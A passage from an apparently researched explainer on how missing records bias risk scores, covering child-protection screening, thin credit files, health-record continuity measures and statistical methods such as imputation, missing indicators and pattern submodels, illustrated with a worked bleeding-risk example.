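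The evaluations are fairly favourable, but they compare the county's decisions before and after the tool and don't compare its accuracy for families with and without records. A Stanford University team found that after the launch, staff investigated about the same share of children but identified more who needed further help. Racial gaps in the county's rate of opening cases shrank. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that the tool reduced the gap between Black and white children in screening decisions by 19%. Two of the three authors helped to build the tool. The ACLU calculated that the tool's policy would label 33% of Black households high risk and 20% of others. The tool could still have narrowed the gap in decisions, because staff using an unequal score may decide more evenly than they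 did without one.

The developers also checked the scores against records from the children's hospital that most of the county's children use, whether or not their families use public services. Children labelled high risk had 1.46 times the odds of treatment for an abusive injury. The odds ratio was 1.60 for non-Black and 1.23 for Black children. As a placebo test, the developers looked at cancer, which the score shouldn't predict, and saw no strong link. For non-Black children, however, the odds ratio for cancer was 1.68, with a confidence interval from 1.16 to 2.43. Some of the association with injuries may therefore come from something other than abuse, such as uneven coverage of families in the hospital data.

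### Thin credit files

Lenders face the same problem with people who have borrowed little. In 2015 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that 26 million adults had no credit record and 19 million had one too thin or too old to score (in 2025 it cut the first figure by about half). Lenders can see these gaps because they get no score. People with slightly more history do get a score, but it doesn't show how little history it is based on.

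In *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson linked the anonymised credit records of about 50 million Americans to data on their mortgages and backgrounds, and compared their credit scores with later defaults. The scores were about 5% less accurate for minority borrowers than for others, and about 10% less accurate for the poorest fifth than for the richest.

A less accurate score can shut people out even if it is perfectly calibrated. Suppose half of all applicants have a 2% risk of default, the other half have a 10% risk, and a lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 4%. For applicants with long credit histories, the score separates the two groups, and the lender approves the safer half. For applicants with thin files, it classifies only 70% correctly. Those it classifies as safer have an average risk of 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%, so the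 lender rejects them. That estimate is correct for the group, but the lender rejects every thin-file applicant, including the half with the same 2% risk as the applicants it approved.

Blattner and Nelson asked whether a better model would fix this, since the scoring formula might have suited the majority and fitted other groups badly. Changing the formula barely helped, and most of the noise came from the sparse credit files themselves. They then built a model of the mortgage market and estimated that equally precise scores would remove about half of the disparity in approval rates. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how lenders would respond and how rejected applicants would have repaid.

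There is some evidence that more data help when a lender's records are incomplete. In *Invisible Primes* (2022), Marco Di Maggio, Dimuthu Ratnadiwakara and Don Carmichael studied an online lending platform that also uses information such as education and employment. A traditional model would have rejected many more of the platform's applicants. Those who gained most had low credit scores and short credit histories but seldom defaulted. However, the platform supplied the data, and its applicants may differ from other borrowers with little credit history.

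### Who has to fill the gap

Institutions that lack a record rarely have to make up for it themselves. Robodebt recipients had to find old payslips or pay the debt. Thin-file borrowers can lengthen their history only by borrowing, which is hard if lenders keep refusing them. Families in Allegheny can't easily fill in missing records, because many may not know that the tool exists, and call screeners don't see the exact inputs behind a score.

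Agencies do not always act on gaps they know about. The Australian department knew that it had no fortnightly payslips and sent the demands anyway. In Allegheny, the screener can tell when a report has no score, but a score of 6 based on one person's jail record looks the same as a 6 based on full histories for a whole household. Similarly, a lender that relies on a credit score alone cannot tell whether it is based on a thin file.

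## Finding out which records are missing

A file with missing records can get the same score as a complete one because the database often has no way to show that a record never arrived. An institution can fix this for new records by storing the outcome of each request. For existing files, it has to use other evidence to work out how much is missing and for whom.

### Storing what happened to each request

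In the worked example, the hospital's software turned 2,000 missing records into "no history" because the field allowed only two values.

| Stored value | What happened | What the hospital knows |
|---|---|---|
| Serious bleed | The other hospital sent the patient's file, which shows a bleed | The patient had a bleed there |
| Asked, found nothing | The other hospital sent the file, which shows no bleed | The patient probably had no bleed there |
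| Asked, no reply | The request failed, or the software could not match the patient | Nothing |
| Never asked | Nobody sent a request | Nothing |

A failed match should be grouped with "no reply", since some of the Los Angeles patients with a "no match found" result did have a file at the other hospital. "Not asked" and "asked but unknown" both leave the history unknown, but for different reasons. A patient with a head injury who can't say whether they take blood thinners may well be sicker than one whom nobody asked, and a model can use that difference only if the data record it. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, already has separate codes for the two.

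The software should also store each value's source and time of arrival. If a source turns out to be faulty, staff can find every file it affected, which VA could not do for some of its transmission faults. Developers can use the arrival times to reconstruct what was on file when someone had to decide, and train on that rather than on finished files as the Allegheny developers did.

Sealed and expunged records are an exception. A value such as "withheld by court order" would reveal that there had been a conviction, so the agency should store the field as if the record had never existed, even though no one could then tell from the data that a record is missing.

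### Comparing local rates with an outside reference

Older files rarely have such codes. The easiest way to check them is to compare how often something appears in the local records with how often it appears in an independent source.

In *Assessing the suitability of general practice electronic health records for clinical prediction model development*, Thuraisingam, Chondros and colleagues (2021) checked which records were missing before building a model to predict knee replacement. They had the records of 201,462 patients with osteoarthritis from 483 Australian general practices. They counted the 68% of patients with no recent body mass index as having a missing value. They counted patients with no osteoarthritis prescription as not taking any medication, so a missing prescription record would not show up as missing. According to the records, 34% of patients were taking medication for the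 disease, compared with 55% of people with osteoarthritis in a national health survey.

Most other characteristics were similar in the two sources. For example, 44% of the patients and 40% of the survey group had high blood pressure. If the patients had been healthier than the survey group, more of the figures would probably have differed, so it is more likely that the records miss some medication. Some of the missing medication may be painkillers that people buy without a prescription.

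In the worked example, the first hospital's files show a serious bleed at the second hospital for 1,000 of 10,000 patients, or 10%. If the second hospital reported that the true figure was 20%, the first would know that half of these histories were missing from its files, but not which patients they belonged to. The comparison also fails if the reference group differs from the patients, which is the problem with comparing the COVID-19 vaccination records with a regional rate.

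### Linking a sample to a fuller source

To find out whose records have gaps, the institution has to link them, person by person, to a fuller source. Thuraisingam and colleagues linked their patients to Australia's national registry of joint replacements and found that the practices' records contained 63% of the knee replacements in the registry. For deaths the share was 59%. The 63% figure is more useful than the share of patients whose records were right about knee replacement, which was 97%. Only about 6% of the patients had had a knee replacement, so a database that recorded none would have been right for about 94%.

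Missing records can also make a disease appear where there is none. In *Impact of Diverse Data Sources on Computational Phenotyping* (2020), Wang, Olson and colleagues used two published algorithms to identify disease in 45,183 Mayo Clinic patients, with and without records from other providers in the region. With Mayo's records alone, the algorithms missed 165 of 620 cases of rheumatoid arthritis (26.6%) and 733 of 5,215 cases of type 2 diabetes (14%). They also wrongly identified 368 people as having type 2 diabetes. For 246 of those people, Mayo's records lacked a diagnosis of type 1 diabetes that another provider had entered.

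The linked sample should give a separate completeness figure for each kind of record, because the gaps can be very uneven. *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data and the claims linked data for target trial emulation studies* (2026) compared records from UF Health, a Florida health system, with Medicare claims for patients with type 2 diabetes. The local records contained 38.3% of the encounters, 68.2% of the deaths and 53.6% of the patients with a long-term blood sugar test. The gaps may be larger for mental health care. HealthExec's *Study finds significant data missing from EHRs* describes a large Massachusetts medical group whose records lacked more than half of behavioural health visits and nearly 90% of acute psychiatric services at hospitals.

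Linking records is error-prone. Yang and colleagues matched 41% of All of Us participants to insurance claims on their first attempt, and a later attempt matched 95%. It would have been badly wrong to assume that the unmatched 59% had received no care elsewhere.

The sample can be fairly small if staff choose it at random. In the worked example, an analyst who assumed that the records were missing at random (MAR) estimated that 319 of the 2,000 patients without a record had a history of bleeding. Suppose staff phone the second hospital to ask about 200 of those patients. The analyst would expect about 32 of them to have a history of bleeding, but staff would find about 100, a difference too large to be plausibly due to chance.

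### Estimating data continuity for everyone else

The linked sample can also be used to train a model to recognise incomplete files from the local records alone. This requires a measure of each patient's data continuity. Lin, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020) used the mean proportion of encounters captured (MPEC) in *External Validation of an Algorithm to Identify Patients with High Data-Completeness*. For each patient, they divided the number of outpatient visits in the local records by the number in the claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two results.

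If a patient had ten outpatient visits and two hospital stays, and the local records contain four of the visits and one of the stays, the score is (4/10 + 1/2) / 2 = 45%. Pooling all 12 encounters would give 5/12 = 42%. The score averages the two proportions to give a hospital stay more weight than an outpatient visit, because diagnoses from hospital stays tend to be more complete and accurate.

MPEC is undefined for patients with no hospital stays, since it then divides by zero. The Harmonized Encounter Proportion Score (HEPS) avoids this. If O and I are the numbers of outpatient and inpatient encounters, then:

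- HEPS = (O in records / O in claims + I in records / I in claims) / 2, if the claims show both kinds
- HEPS = O in records / O in claims, if the claims show only outpatient visits
- HEPS = I in records / I in claims, if the claims show only hospital stays
- HEPS = −1, meaning no score, if the claims show neither

A patient with four of ten visits captured and no hospital stays scores 40%. Counting the absent stays as zero would halve that score just because the patient had not been in hospital.

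Lin and colleagues found that the mean proportion of encounters captured (MPEC) averaged 27% among 80,588 Medicare patients in a Massachusetts system and 26% among 33,207 in a North Carolina one. They built a model in Massachusetts that estimates MPEC from signs that a patient uses the system for routine care, such as a flu vaccine, a cancer screening test or repeated visits to the same doctor. In North Carolina, it predicted which patients had an MPEC of at least 60% with an AUROC of 0.86. For the 20% of patients with the highest estimates, the local records captured an average of 60% of cases across 40 conditions and drug types, compared with 17% for everyone else. Because patients change doctors, they reassessed each person every 365 days.

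The estimates also show which patients' risk scores are reliable. *Data leakage due to care provided outside of the study electronic health record system* (Lin, 2022) tested HAS-BLED, which scores the risk of a major bleed in patients with atrial fibrillation, who often need a blood thinner. With local records alone, the score was off by two categories for 12% of high-continuity patients and 55% of the rest. In the quarter of patients with the lowest estimated continuity, HAS-BLED had an AUROC of 0.549 with local records, barely better than guessing, and 0.753 with claims added. In the top quarter, adding claims raised it only from 0.750 to 0.781.

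### How much continuity is enough

In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for a threshold. They linked records from OneFlorida+, a research network, to Florida Medicaid claims and followed each adult for a year. The mean HEPS was 20%, and 92% of patients scored below 50%.

They then compared how common 30 chronic conditions and 12 types of medication were in the local records and in the linked data. They used the standardised difference, which is the gap between the two percentages divided by their pooled standard deviation. Researchers often accept a value below 0.10. For patients with a HEPS under 10%, the average was 0.29 for conditions and 0.32 for medications. The average fell below 0.10 at a HEPS of about 30%, so Lee and colleagues defined high continuity as 30% or more.

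This threshold suits research that compares groups but is lenient for decisions about individuals. If 5% of patients have a condition and the local records show it for 3%, the standardised difference is only about 0.10, even though two in five cases are missing. The threshold also varies with the setting. Lin and colleagues needed a threshold of 60% to meet a similar benchmark in their older patients.

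Lee and colleagues trained models on 5,462 patients to predict high continuity from local data, and tested them on 3,364 patients from later years. The best model had an AUROC of 0.77. Its strongest predictors included the number of outpatient visits and whether the file had a body mass index. An "unknown" smoking status predicted low continuity, so a flagged gap in one field can help reveal silent gaps in others. Fewer than half of the patients the model labels high-continuity really are, because about 24% of patients had high continuity and the model's specificity was 72%.

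It also made more mistakes about some groups than others, missing 60% of the Hispanic patients who had high continuity, compared with 35% of white and 25% of Black patients. Lee and colleagues applied adversarial debiasing, which trains a model against a second one that is trained to predict the patient's ethnic group from the first one's output. The miss rate for Hispanic patients fell to 46%, but the rate for white patients rose to 50%. In a separate comparison of Black and white patients, the rate for Black patients doubled to 50%. The rates became more equal largely because they rose for the groups where they had been lowest.

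A version with fewer inputs did better on this measure. Debiasing cut its miss rate for Hispanic patients from 52% to 25%, and the rate for white patients was 33% afterward. But these inputs transferred poorly when Lee and colleagues tested their models, without retraining, on 14,567 commercially insured adults in Louisiana. The boosted-tree model that used them had an AUROC of 0.65, while the versions with other inputs scored between 0.74 and 0.81. The 30% threshold still worked in Louisiana.

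The link between ethnicity and continuity differed between Florida and Louisiana. In Florida, 17% of Hispanic patients had high continuity, compared with 25% of white and 28% of Black patients, while in Louisiana Hispanic patients were the group most likely to have high continuity. An institution that uses a continuity model developed elsewhere should therefore test it on a linked sample of its own patients, separately for each group.

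Institutions without claims data have a weaker option that needs no outside data. Sulieman (2025) adjusted a continuity model for All of Us by training it to predict whether a participant would have a visit in the following year. The model can also be simple: in *Application of a data continuity prediction algorithm*, Flory, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that five variables from the records worked as well as more complex models.

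### What continuity scores get wrong

All these scores treat claims as the full record, but claims leave out uninsured and cash care. In the All of Us comparison, they contained a third fewer drug codes than the health records, perhaps because they omit non-prescription medicines. The quality of claims also varies by place and year. *Completeness and quality of comprehensive managed care data compared with fee-for-service data* (2025) checked Medicaid claims from managed-care plans and found no serious concerns about any measure in only 349 of 540 combinations of state and year. For an uninsured patient, a high score may mean only that neither source recorded the care.

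A sparse file may also belong to a healthy person who rarely needs a doctor. Lee and colleagues say that their model cannot reliably distinguish these people from patients who go elsewhere. The two groups are equally uninformative for research, but a decision-support model that gives both a low risk will be right only about the healthy people. The estimates are better for ranking patients by data continuity than for measuring it, and *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity* (2022), an update of the Lin model based on 264,099 patients, recommends using them only to rank.

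Researchers often respond to low continuity by dropping the patients who have it. In Florida, a perfect filter at 30% would have kept 25% of white patients and 17% of Hispanic patients. The original model's errors would have cut these to about 16% and 7%. In the 2022 update, high- and low-continuity patients had similar illnesses, but everyone in that study was at least 65 and had Medicare, so the result may not apply to people with unstable insurance. Developers of a decision-support model have another reason to keep all patients, because the hospital will still have to make decisions about anyone they drop. They can instead use the continuity estimate as an input and to flag a blank history as "probably incomplete".

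### Monitoring what arrives

A gap in the records can widen after staff measure it. Once the software stores the outcome of each request, staff can calculate the share of requests that got a reply (the arrival rate) for every source, site and week.

If the 10,000 patients in the worked example come in over 50 weeks, staff send 200 requests a week and get replies to about 160 (80%). Chance alone would move the weekly rate by about 3 percentage points either way, so a rate of 76% is unremarkable, but 68% justifies a phone call. At a clinic with 20 requests a week, the rate would swing by about 9 points, and staff would have to pool several weeks to tell a real fall from chance. For sources that send data without a request, such as a laboratory, staff can track results per 100 visits instead.

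Patients' health and habits rarely change in a week, so a sudden fall in records usually means there is a problem with the data. An interface may have failed, a contract may have lapsed, or a site may have changed its software. A fall in one source across every site is probably due to a fault at the source, while a fall in every source at one site is more likely due to that site's own system. At All of Us, Sulieman used continuity scores to look for sites with missing data. Yang and colleagues suggest checking each site's records against claims.

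Until someone finds the cause, the software should store the missing replies as "no reply", and staff should review the scores it has produced since the fall began. If the records stopped altogether and the software stored the blanks as "no history", the model in the worked example would give all 10,000 patients a 5% risk and predict 500 bleeds instead of the 1,000 that occur. Its average prediction would drop from 7.5% to 5%, which a manager might mistake for a real fall in risk.

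Staff also need to watch the content of the replies. In a normal week about 20 of the 160 replies show a serious bleed. If that number falls to five while the replies keep coming, the files are probably arriving with something missing. Neither count would have caught VA's fault, in which prescriptions arrived on time with the wrong drug numbers. To catch that kind of error, staff have to send a test patient's record through the system and check what a doctor sees.

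## Choosing how the model handles a missing input

When a record is missing and the software marks it as missing, the model can still estimate that patient's risk. Developers have to choose whether to fill in an estimated value or let the model use the fact that the record is missing as information. The two methods can give the same patient very different risks, partly because they estimate different probabilities.

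### Two probabilities for the same patient

In the head-injury example from Catoire and colleagues, badly injured patients may be unable to answer when staff ask whether they take anticoagulants. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them have a severe brain injury. Of those 100, 50 can't answer, and neither can 90 of the other 900, perhaps because they are drunk or don't speak the language.

| | Severe injury | No severe injury | Risk |
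|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 50 | 810 | 5.8% |
| Couldn't answer | 50 | 90 | 35.7% |
| All patients | 100 | 900 | 10% |

If staff know nothing else about a patient who can't answer, there are two reasonable estimates of the risk. If the model ignores the missing answer, the estimate is 10%, which is the missingness-unconditional probability P(Y | O), where Y is the outcome and O is the observed values. If the model takes the missing answer into account, the estimate is 36%, which is the missingness-conditional probability P(Y | O, M), where M is the missingness pattern.

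Patients who answer also have two probabilities. For someone who reports taking anticoagulants, the missingness-unconditional probability is the risk among everyone who takes them, including people who couldn't say so. The missingness-conditional probability is the risk among people who reported taking them, and it is lower because being able to answer is a good sign.

The two probabilities are equal when the pattern of missing values adds no information about the outcome beyond the observed values. They can differ even when data are missing at random (MAR). The head-injury answers are MAR once the diagnosis is on file, but the probabilities are 10% and 36%.

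The missingness-conditional probability uses more information, so it gives more accurate predictions on average. But it relies on records going missing for the same reasons in use as in training. If the hospital starts getting medication lists from pharmacies, a missing list no longer suggests an unconscious patient, and the 36% estimate is wrong. The missingness-unconditional probability doesn't depend on why records go missing, so developers who expect such a change may prefer it. Catoire and colleagues advise choosing the target before designing the model.

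### Predicting when data are missing not at random

Statisticians usually warn that data missing not at random (MNAR) will bias an analysis, and the worked example shows this for the parameters that link complete inputs to the outcome. The analyst who assumed the data were missing at random (MAR) estimated 319 missing histories of bleeding instead of 1,000. A risk model fitted to the filled-in data would then give patients with a history a 35% risk instead of 30%, and those without one 6.2% instead of 5%. Adding more patients would not reduce this error.

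The hospital can still predict the bleeding risk for patients without a record, even without knowing their histories, because it has 2,000 such patients, of whom 350 bled. Developers always see a patient's recorded inputs and which inputs are missing, so they can estimate the outcome rate for each combination, whatever caused the gaps. The missingness-unconditional probability for patients with a history is harder to estimate, because it averages over everyone with a history, and nobody can tell which of the 2,000 patients had one.

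Estimating the missingness-conditional probability still requires flagged gaps, enough patients with each pattern of missing records, and a model flexible enough to fit those patterns. Records must also go missing for the same reasons after launch, and the hospital must know the outcomes. If the hospital learned of only 24% of the bleeds, the model would estimate a 4.2% risk for patients with a missing record and wrongly treat the gap as a sign of lower risk.

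For the missingness-unconditional probability, MAR is enough, and Catoire and colleagues prove that a somewhat weaker condition is also enough. Whether an input is missing may depend on the observed inputs and the outcome, but not on the missing inputs. The analyst must then leave out patients whose outcome is unknown, and the reasons for unknown outcomes must meet similar conditions. If whether an input is missing depends on its own value, as in the worked example, the analyst generally needs an explicit model of why records go missing, and can't confirm that model from the data.

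### Filling the gap with an estimate

Mean imputation fills each gap with the average value. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other inputs. Multiple imputation randomly draws several plausible values for each gap, fits the model to each completed copy of the data and pools the results, so the analysis reflects the uncertainty about the missing values.

In the worked example, 1,000 of the 8,000 records that arrived (12.5%) show a past serious bleed. Suppose the hospital keeps its original model, with risks of 30% and 5%, and assumes that patients without a record have the same mix of histories as those with one. The model then gives each of them a risk of 0.125 × 30% + 0.875 × 5% = 8.1%. At that risk, the hospital would expect about 163 bleeds among the 2,000 patients without a record, but 350 occur. The 8.1% is also lower than the missingness-unconditional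 probability of 10%, because patients with a history are more likely to have missing records.

The result also depends on how the software uses the average. If the model is a logistic regression and the software enters 0.125 in the history field, the predicted risk is 6.4%, because a logistic model's risk at the average input is not the average of the risks. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that filling each gap with its exact expected value and then applying a perfect model for complete data usually does not give the best prediction. The loss is small if the risk changes in nearly a straight line with the missing input, or if the other inputs predict the missing value precisely.

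Multiple imputation that uses the known outcomes gives the 2,000 patients a risk of 10%, the correct missingness-unconditional probability. But it gives incorrect risks of 35% and 6.2% to patients whose records arrived. It is also awkward to use in a clinic, because a new patient's outcome is unknown and the standard procedure is to add the patient to the original data and run the imputation again. Few hospitals that use a published model have its original data, whereas regression imputation needs only the saved equations.

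A model trained on data that already stored missing records as "no history" gives the 2,000 patients an estimate of 7.8%, the average for everyone without a bleed on file.

### When a filled-in value acts as a flag

Developers often fill in missing values before training the model, an approach Le Morvan and colleagues call impute-then-regress. Suppose the history field contains 1 for patients with a bleed, 0 for those without and 0.125 for the 2,000 whose record is missing. Only patients with missing records have the value 0.125, so it identifies them as clearly as a flag would. A decision tree trained on these data can put the 2,000 patients in their own group and learn that their risk is 17.5%.

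Le Morvan and colleagues proved that a model trained on filled-in values estimates the missingness-conditional probability for almost any way of filling them in, whatever the reasons for the gaps, if the model is flexible enough and has unlimited data. Three inputs are like the three dimensions of a room. Patients with complete records can be anywhere in the room. If one input is missing and a formula fills it in from the other two, the patients with that gap all lie on a surface. If two are missing, they lie on a curve, and if all three are missing, they lie at a single point. Two surfaces may cross, but usually only along a line, where almost no patients lie. A patient's position therefore nearly always shows which inputs were missing, so the model can learn the right risks for each pattern of missing inputs.

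The proof assumes continuous inputs, such as weight. It doesn't cover a yes/no field in which the software stores every missing value as 0, because those patients get the same value as patients whose true value is 0. Rounding can cause a milder version of the problem. If the software fills missing blood pressures with 130, some other patients will have a measured value of 130.

The model may also need a great deal of data, because the best prediction can jump between a patient on one of the surfaces and a nearby patient with complete records, and such jumps are hard to learn. More accurate imputation doesn't generally remove the jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to fill the gaps and predict the outcome together. In their simulations, it did better than the methods that separated the two steps.

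### Using the gap as an input

A missing indicator is an extra input that equals 1 if a value is missing and 0 otherwise. In the worked example, it lets the model learn a risk of 30% for patients with a history, 5% for those without one and 17.5% for those whose record is missing.

An indicator alone raises or lowers the predicted risk for everyone missing the record, but it cannot change the effect of the other inputs. These may matter more when a record is missing. Age, for example, may partly stand in for an unknown medical history. Interaction terms let the effect of age depend on the indicator. With enough of them, the model is equivalent to a separate model for each missingness pattern, as the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* explains.

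Developers can also build the separate models directly. Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, call them pattern submodels. Developers train each one only on patients with the same pattern of missing inputs, using only the inputs present in that pattern, so nobody has to fill in missing values. A new patient gets a prediction from the submodel that matches the pattern in their file.

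They argue that this approach is best because the expected error over all patients is the average of the expected errors in each pattern, weighted by how common the patterns are. Minimizing the error in each pattern therefore minimizes the overall error. This holds for measures such as squared error, but not for the AUROC, which also compares patients with different patterns. The argument also assumes enough data to fit every submodel well.

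Training each submodel only on its own patients matters. If the hospital fitted a model that leaves out the outside record to all 10,000 patients, it would get 10% for those whose record is missing. Such models, which Mercaldo and Blume call complete-case submodels, are trained on more patients, but they treat people whose record is missing as if they were like everyone else.

Some decision trees accept missing inputs directly. A tree splits patients into groups by criteria such as whether they are over 65. If an input is missing for some patients, the software tries putting them on each side of the split, or in a group of their own, and keeps whichever option predicts best. With enough data, such trees estimate the probability of the outcome given both the recorded inputs and which inputs are missing. Missing records still need to be flagged, because a tree can't distinguish patients whose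 records are missing from those with no history if both are entered as "no history".

The table compares the methods on the worked example.

| Method | Risk with a history | Risk with no history | Risk with a missing record | Bleeds predicted among the 2,000 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps stored as "no history" after training | 30% | 5% | 5% | 100 | Neither |
| Gaps stored as "no history" before training | 30% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 156 | Neither |
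| Original model, gaps filled from records that arrived | 30% | 5% | 8.1% | 163 | Unconditional, if patients with and without records are alike |
| Multiple imputation using outcomes | 35% | 6.2% | 10% | 200 | Unconditional |
| Complete-case submodels | 30% | 5% | 10% | 200 | Unconditional, in simple cases |
| Missing indicator, pattern submodels or a tree that accepts gaps | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 350 | Conditional |
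| True values | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 350 | |

None of these methods can identify which of the 2,000 patients had a bleed. The 17.5% risk is the correct average for the group, but half of its members have a 30% risk and half have a 5% risk.

### Too many patterns

If each of d inputs can be present or absent, there are 2^d possible patterns. Ten inputs give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. Developers can't fit a separate submodel to each pattern.

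Far fewer patterns tend to occur in practice. In the preprint of *Missing Data and Prediction* (2017), Mercaldo and Blume used data on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients with ten physiological measurements, such as heart rate and blood oxygen. Only 23 of the 1,024 possible patterns of missing measurements appeared. For patterns with 22 patients or fewer, they used complete-case submodels, which can use data from patients with other patterns.

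Pattern submodels predicted no better than multiple imputation on these data. They did better only after Mercaldo and Blume added 25 points to the outcome, a score from 0 to 100, for every patient without a blood oxygen measurement. The total error of the pattern submodels was then about half that of the complete-case submodels. The advantage of pattern submodels therefore depends on how strongly missingness is related to the outcome, and a 25-point difference is very large.

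Developers can also limit separate submodels to the inputs that matter most. *Sharing pattern submodels for prediction with missing values* (2022) notes that the best submodels may have much in common, in which case fitting them separately wastes data. It instead gives all patterns a common model and lets each depart from it only where the data justify it. During training, developers can also delete records at random from complete files to create more examples of rare patterns, although these patients may differ from those whose records were lost.

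### Results on hospital records

A study can have too few patients for each pattern of missing inputs. *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich, 2026) predicts hospital admission for 707 patients in North Carolina from an index of ten measurements that reflect the effects of long-term stress on the body. The traditional index counts a missing test as healthy, but more than 99% of the patients had no result for creatinine clearance, a test of kidney function.

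The patients fell into 16 missingness patterns of 1 to 243 patients each, and only 117 patients were admitted. Pattern submodels built with random forests, which combine many decision trees, had an AUROC of 0.72 on their training data. On held-out patients, the AUROC was 0.60 and the predicted probabilities were badly calibrated. Simple summaries, such as the share of a patient's available test results that were unhealthy, did about as well. A developer who looked only at the training data would have picked the pattern submodels.

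Catoire and colleagues compared three methods on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, of whom 147 had severe injuries. Age was always recorded, but information on mental state, oxygen levels or blood-clotting problems was missing for 37.5% of patients. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Pattern submodels scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with missing indicators 0.299.

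The pattern submodels barely beat a model that gave every patient the average risk of 21.7%, which would have scored about 0.170. Both imputation models did much worse than that. Catoire and colleagues suggest that the model with indicators did badly because it lacked interaction terms. That may be true, but it can't explain why multiple imputation without indicators also did worse than predicting the average risk. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how imputation performs when done well. The pattern submodels also did worse than multiple imputation for the rarer patterns, which had 45 patients or fewer.

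The Bordeaux data also show how hard it is to guess what a gap means. Of the patients with no oxygen information, 40% had severe injuries, compared with 18% of the others, even though Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may not measure oxygen levels in patients who look stable. Patients with missing information about clotting problems, the closest case to the anticoagulant example, had severe injuries only slightly more often than the others (24% against 21%).

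*Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) had far more patients and tests than the other two studies. It used twelve laboratory tests from 105,198 stays at Duke University Hospital to predict whether a patient would die on the ward or move to intensive care within the next 12 hours. In any 12-hour period, five of the tests were missing for about half of the patients, and the other seven for about 90%. Doctors had measured arterial oxygen at some point for 71% of patients who deteriorated and 16% of those who did not.

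Sun and colleagues tried five ways of handling the gaps with three kinds of model. Conditional imputation, which draws a plausible result based on the patient's other data and assumes results are missing at random (MAR), did worst in every model. This is probably because it learns from patients whose doctors were worried enough to order the test. Carrying forward any earlier result, and filling in a normal value if there was none, worked best for the two models that treated each 12-hour period separately. For a neural network that followed patients over time, the best methods were a category for "unknown" and a learned representation of the gap, which works like a more flexible missing indicator.

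The study measured only how well the models ranked patients, so it doesn't show whether their probabilities were right. Also, its results were missing because doctors had decided not to order the tests. If a result is missing because another hospital ran the test, filling in a normal value could be a mistake.

Missing-value indicators don't always help. *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, a simulation based on health records and falls among older adults, found no overall benefit from adding them to models of repeated measurements. But its imputation of yes/no values was little better than guessing, which may have affected the result.

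### Matching development, validation and use

Developers may handle missing inputs one way when they build a model and another way when they test it, and the hospital may use a third. In the worked example, suppose the developers test the original model only on the 8,000 patients whose records arrived. It predicts 650 bleeds, and 650 occur. The hospital then uses the model for all 10,000 patients and stores missing records as "no history". The model now predicts 750 bleeds, but 1,000 occur. The test was accurate, but it didn't include patients whose records were missing.

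Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues (2022), in *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data*, simulated this problem with a model that had two inputs, one of which could be missing. They varied how often the input was missing, why it was missing, and how strongly it affected the outcome, for a total of 864 combinations. In each, they compared regression imputation and multiple imputation, with and without the outcome in the imputation step and with and without missing indicators.

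If all inputs would be available once the model was in use, multiple imputation that included the outcome was the best way to handle gaps in the training data. If new patients could have missing inputs, leaving the outcome out of the imputation at every stage gave better-calibrated predictions, because the hospital can't use a new patient's outcome to fill in their missing values.

Regression imputation should leave out the outcome in either case, because filling in a patient's missing value from the outcome makes the link between the two look stronger than it is, and the model then predicts risks that are too extreme. Multiple imputation largely avoids this problem because it draws values at random. When regression imputation left out the outcome, it often did as well as multiple imputation, and it is easier to use in a clinic.

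Adding indicators for missing values helped most when the gaps depended on the outcome and new patients had the same kind of gaps. Models with these indicators sometimes predicted better than a model trained on complete data, because the gaps gave information about the outcome that the missing values would not have given.

Missing-data indicators did harm if the gaps depended on the outcome during training but new patients had complete data. In the head-injury example, the model learns that patients who can't answer have a 36% risk and that those who can have a 5.8% risk on average. If the hospital then gets every patient's medication list from pharmacies, the indicator is always 0, and the model gives an average risk of 5.8% although 10% of patients have a severe injury. This would not happen in the bleeding example, because the gaps there depend on the patient's history, and the risks of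 30% and 5% would stay correct if every record started to arrive.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, extended this work to testing. They simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for development and 100,000 for validation, and let the reasons for missing data differ between the two groups. They compared five ways of using a model: requiring complete data, or handling gaps with mean imputation, regression imputation, multiple imputation or pattern submodels.

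If the model will require complete data once deployed, they recommend multiple imputation that includes the outcome for both development and validation. When gaps depended on both the missing value and the outcome, neither this nor any other method gave unbiased test results. If the model will allow gaps, developers should handle them the same way in development, validation and deployment. Some combinations of methods worked in particular scenarios, but none worked reliably.

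The bias in the test results depended mainly on how the testers handled missing inputs, and much less on how the developers had. A hospital testing someone else's model should therefore handle missing inputs the way it plans to when using the model, even if the developers handled them differently.

Tsvetanova and colleagues also tried the methods on 6,600 patients who had lung surgery in north-west England, 204 of whom died within 90 days. For models meant to be used with regression imputation or multiple imputation, testing with either method gave similar results, while testing with mean imputation, pattern submodels or only complete records gave quite different ones. The registry data excluded any variable with more than 20% of values missing, so the differences might be larger in ordinary records.

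Tsvetanova and colleagues recommend starting from how the model will be used and working backwards to how it is developed. QRISK, a widely used British model of cardiovascular risk, handles missing data differently in development and in use. Its developers used multiple imputation that included the outcome, which suits a model that requires complete data, but the tool fills in average values when a patient's are missing. Ideally, Tsvetanova and colleagues would have one model for complete records and another for incomplete ones, each tested on the patients it is meant for, but developers rarely do this.

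## When the reasons for missing records change

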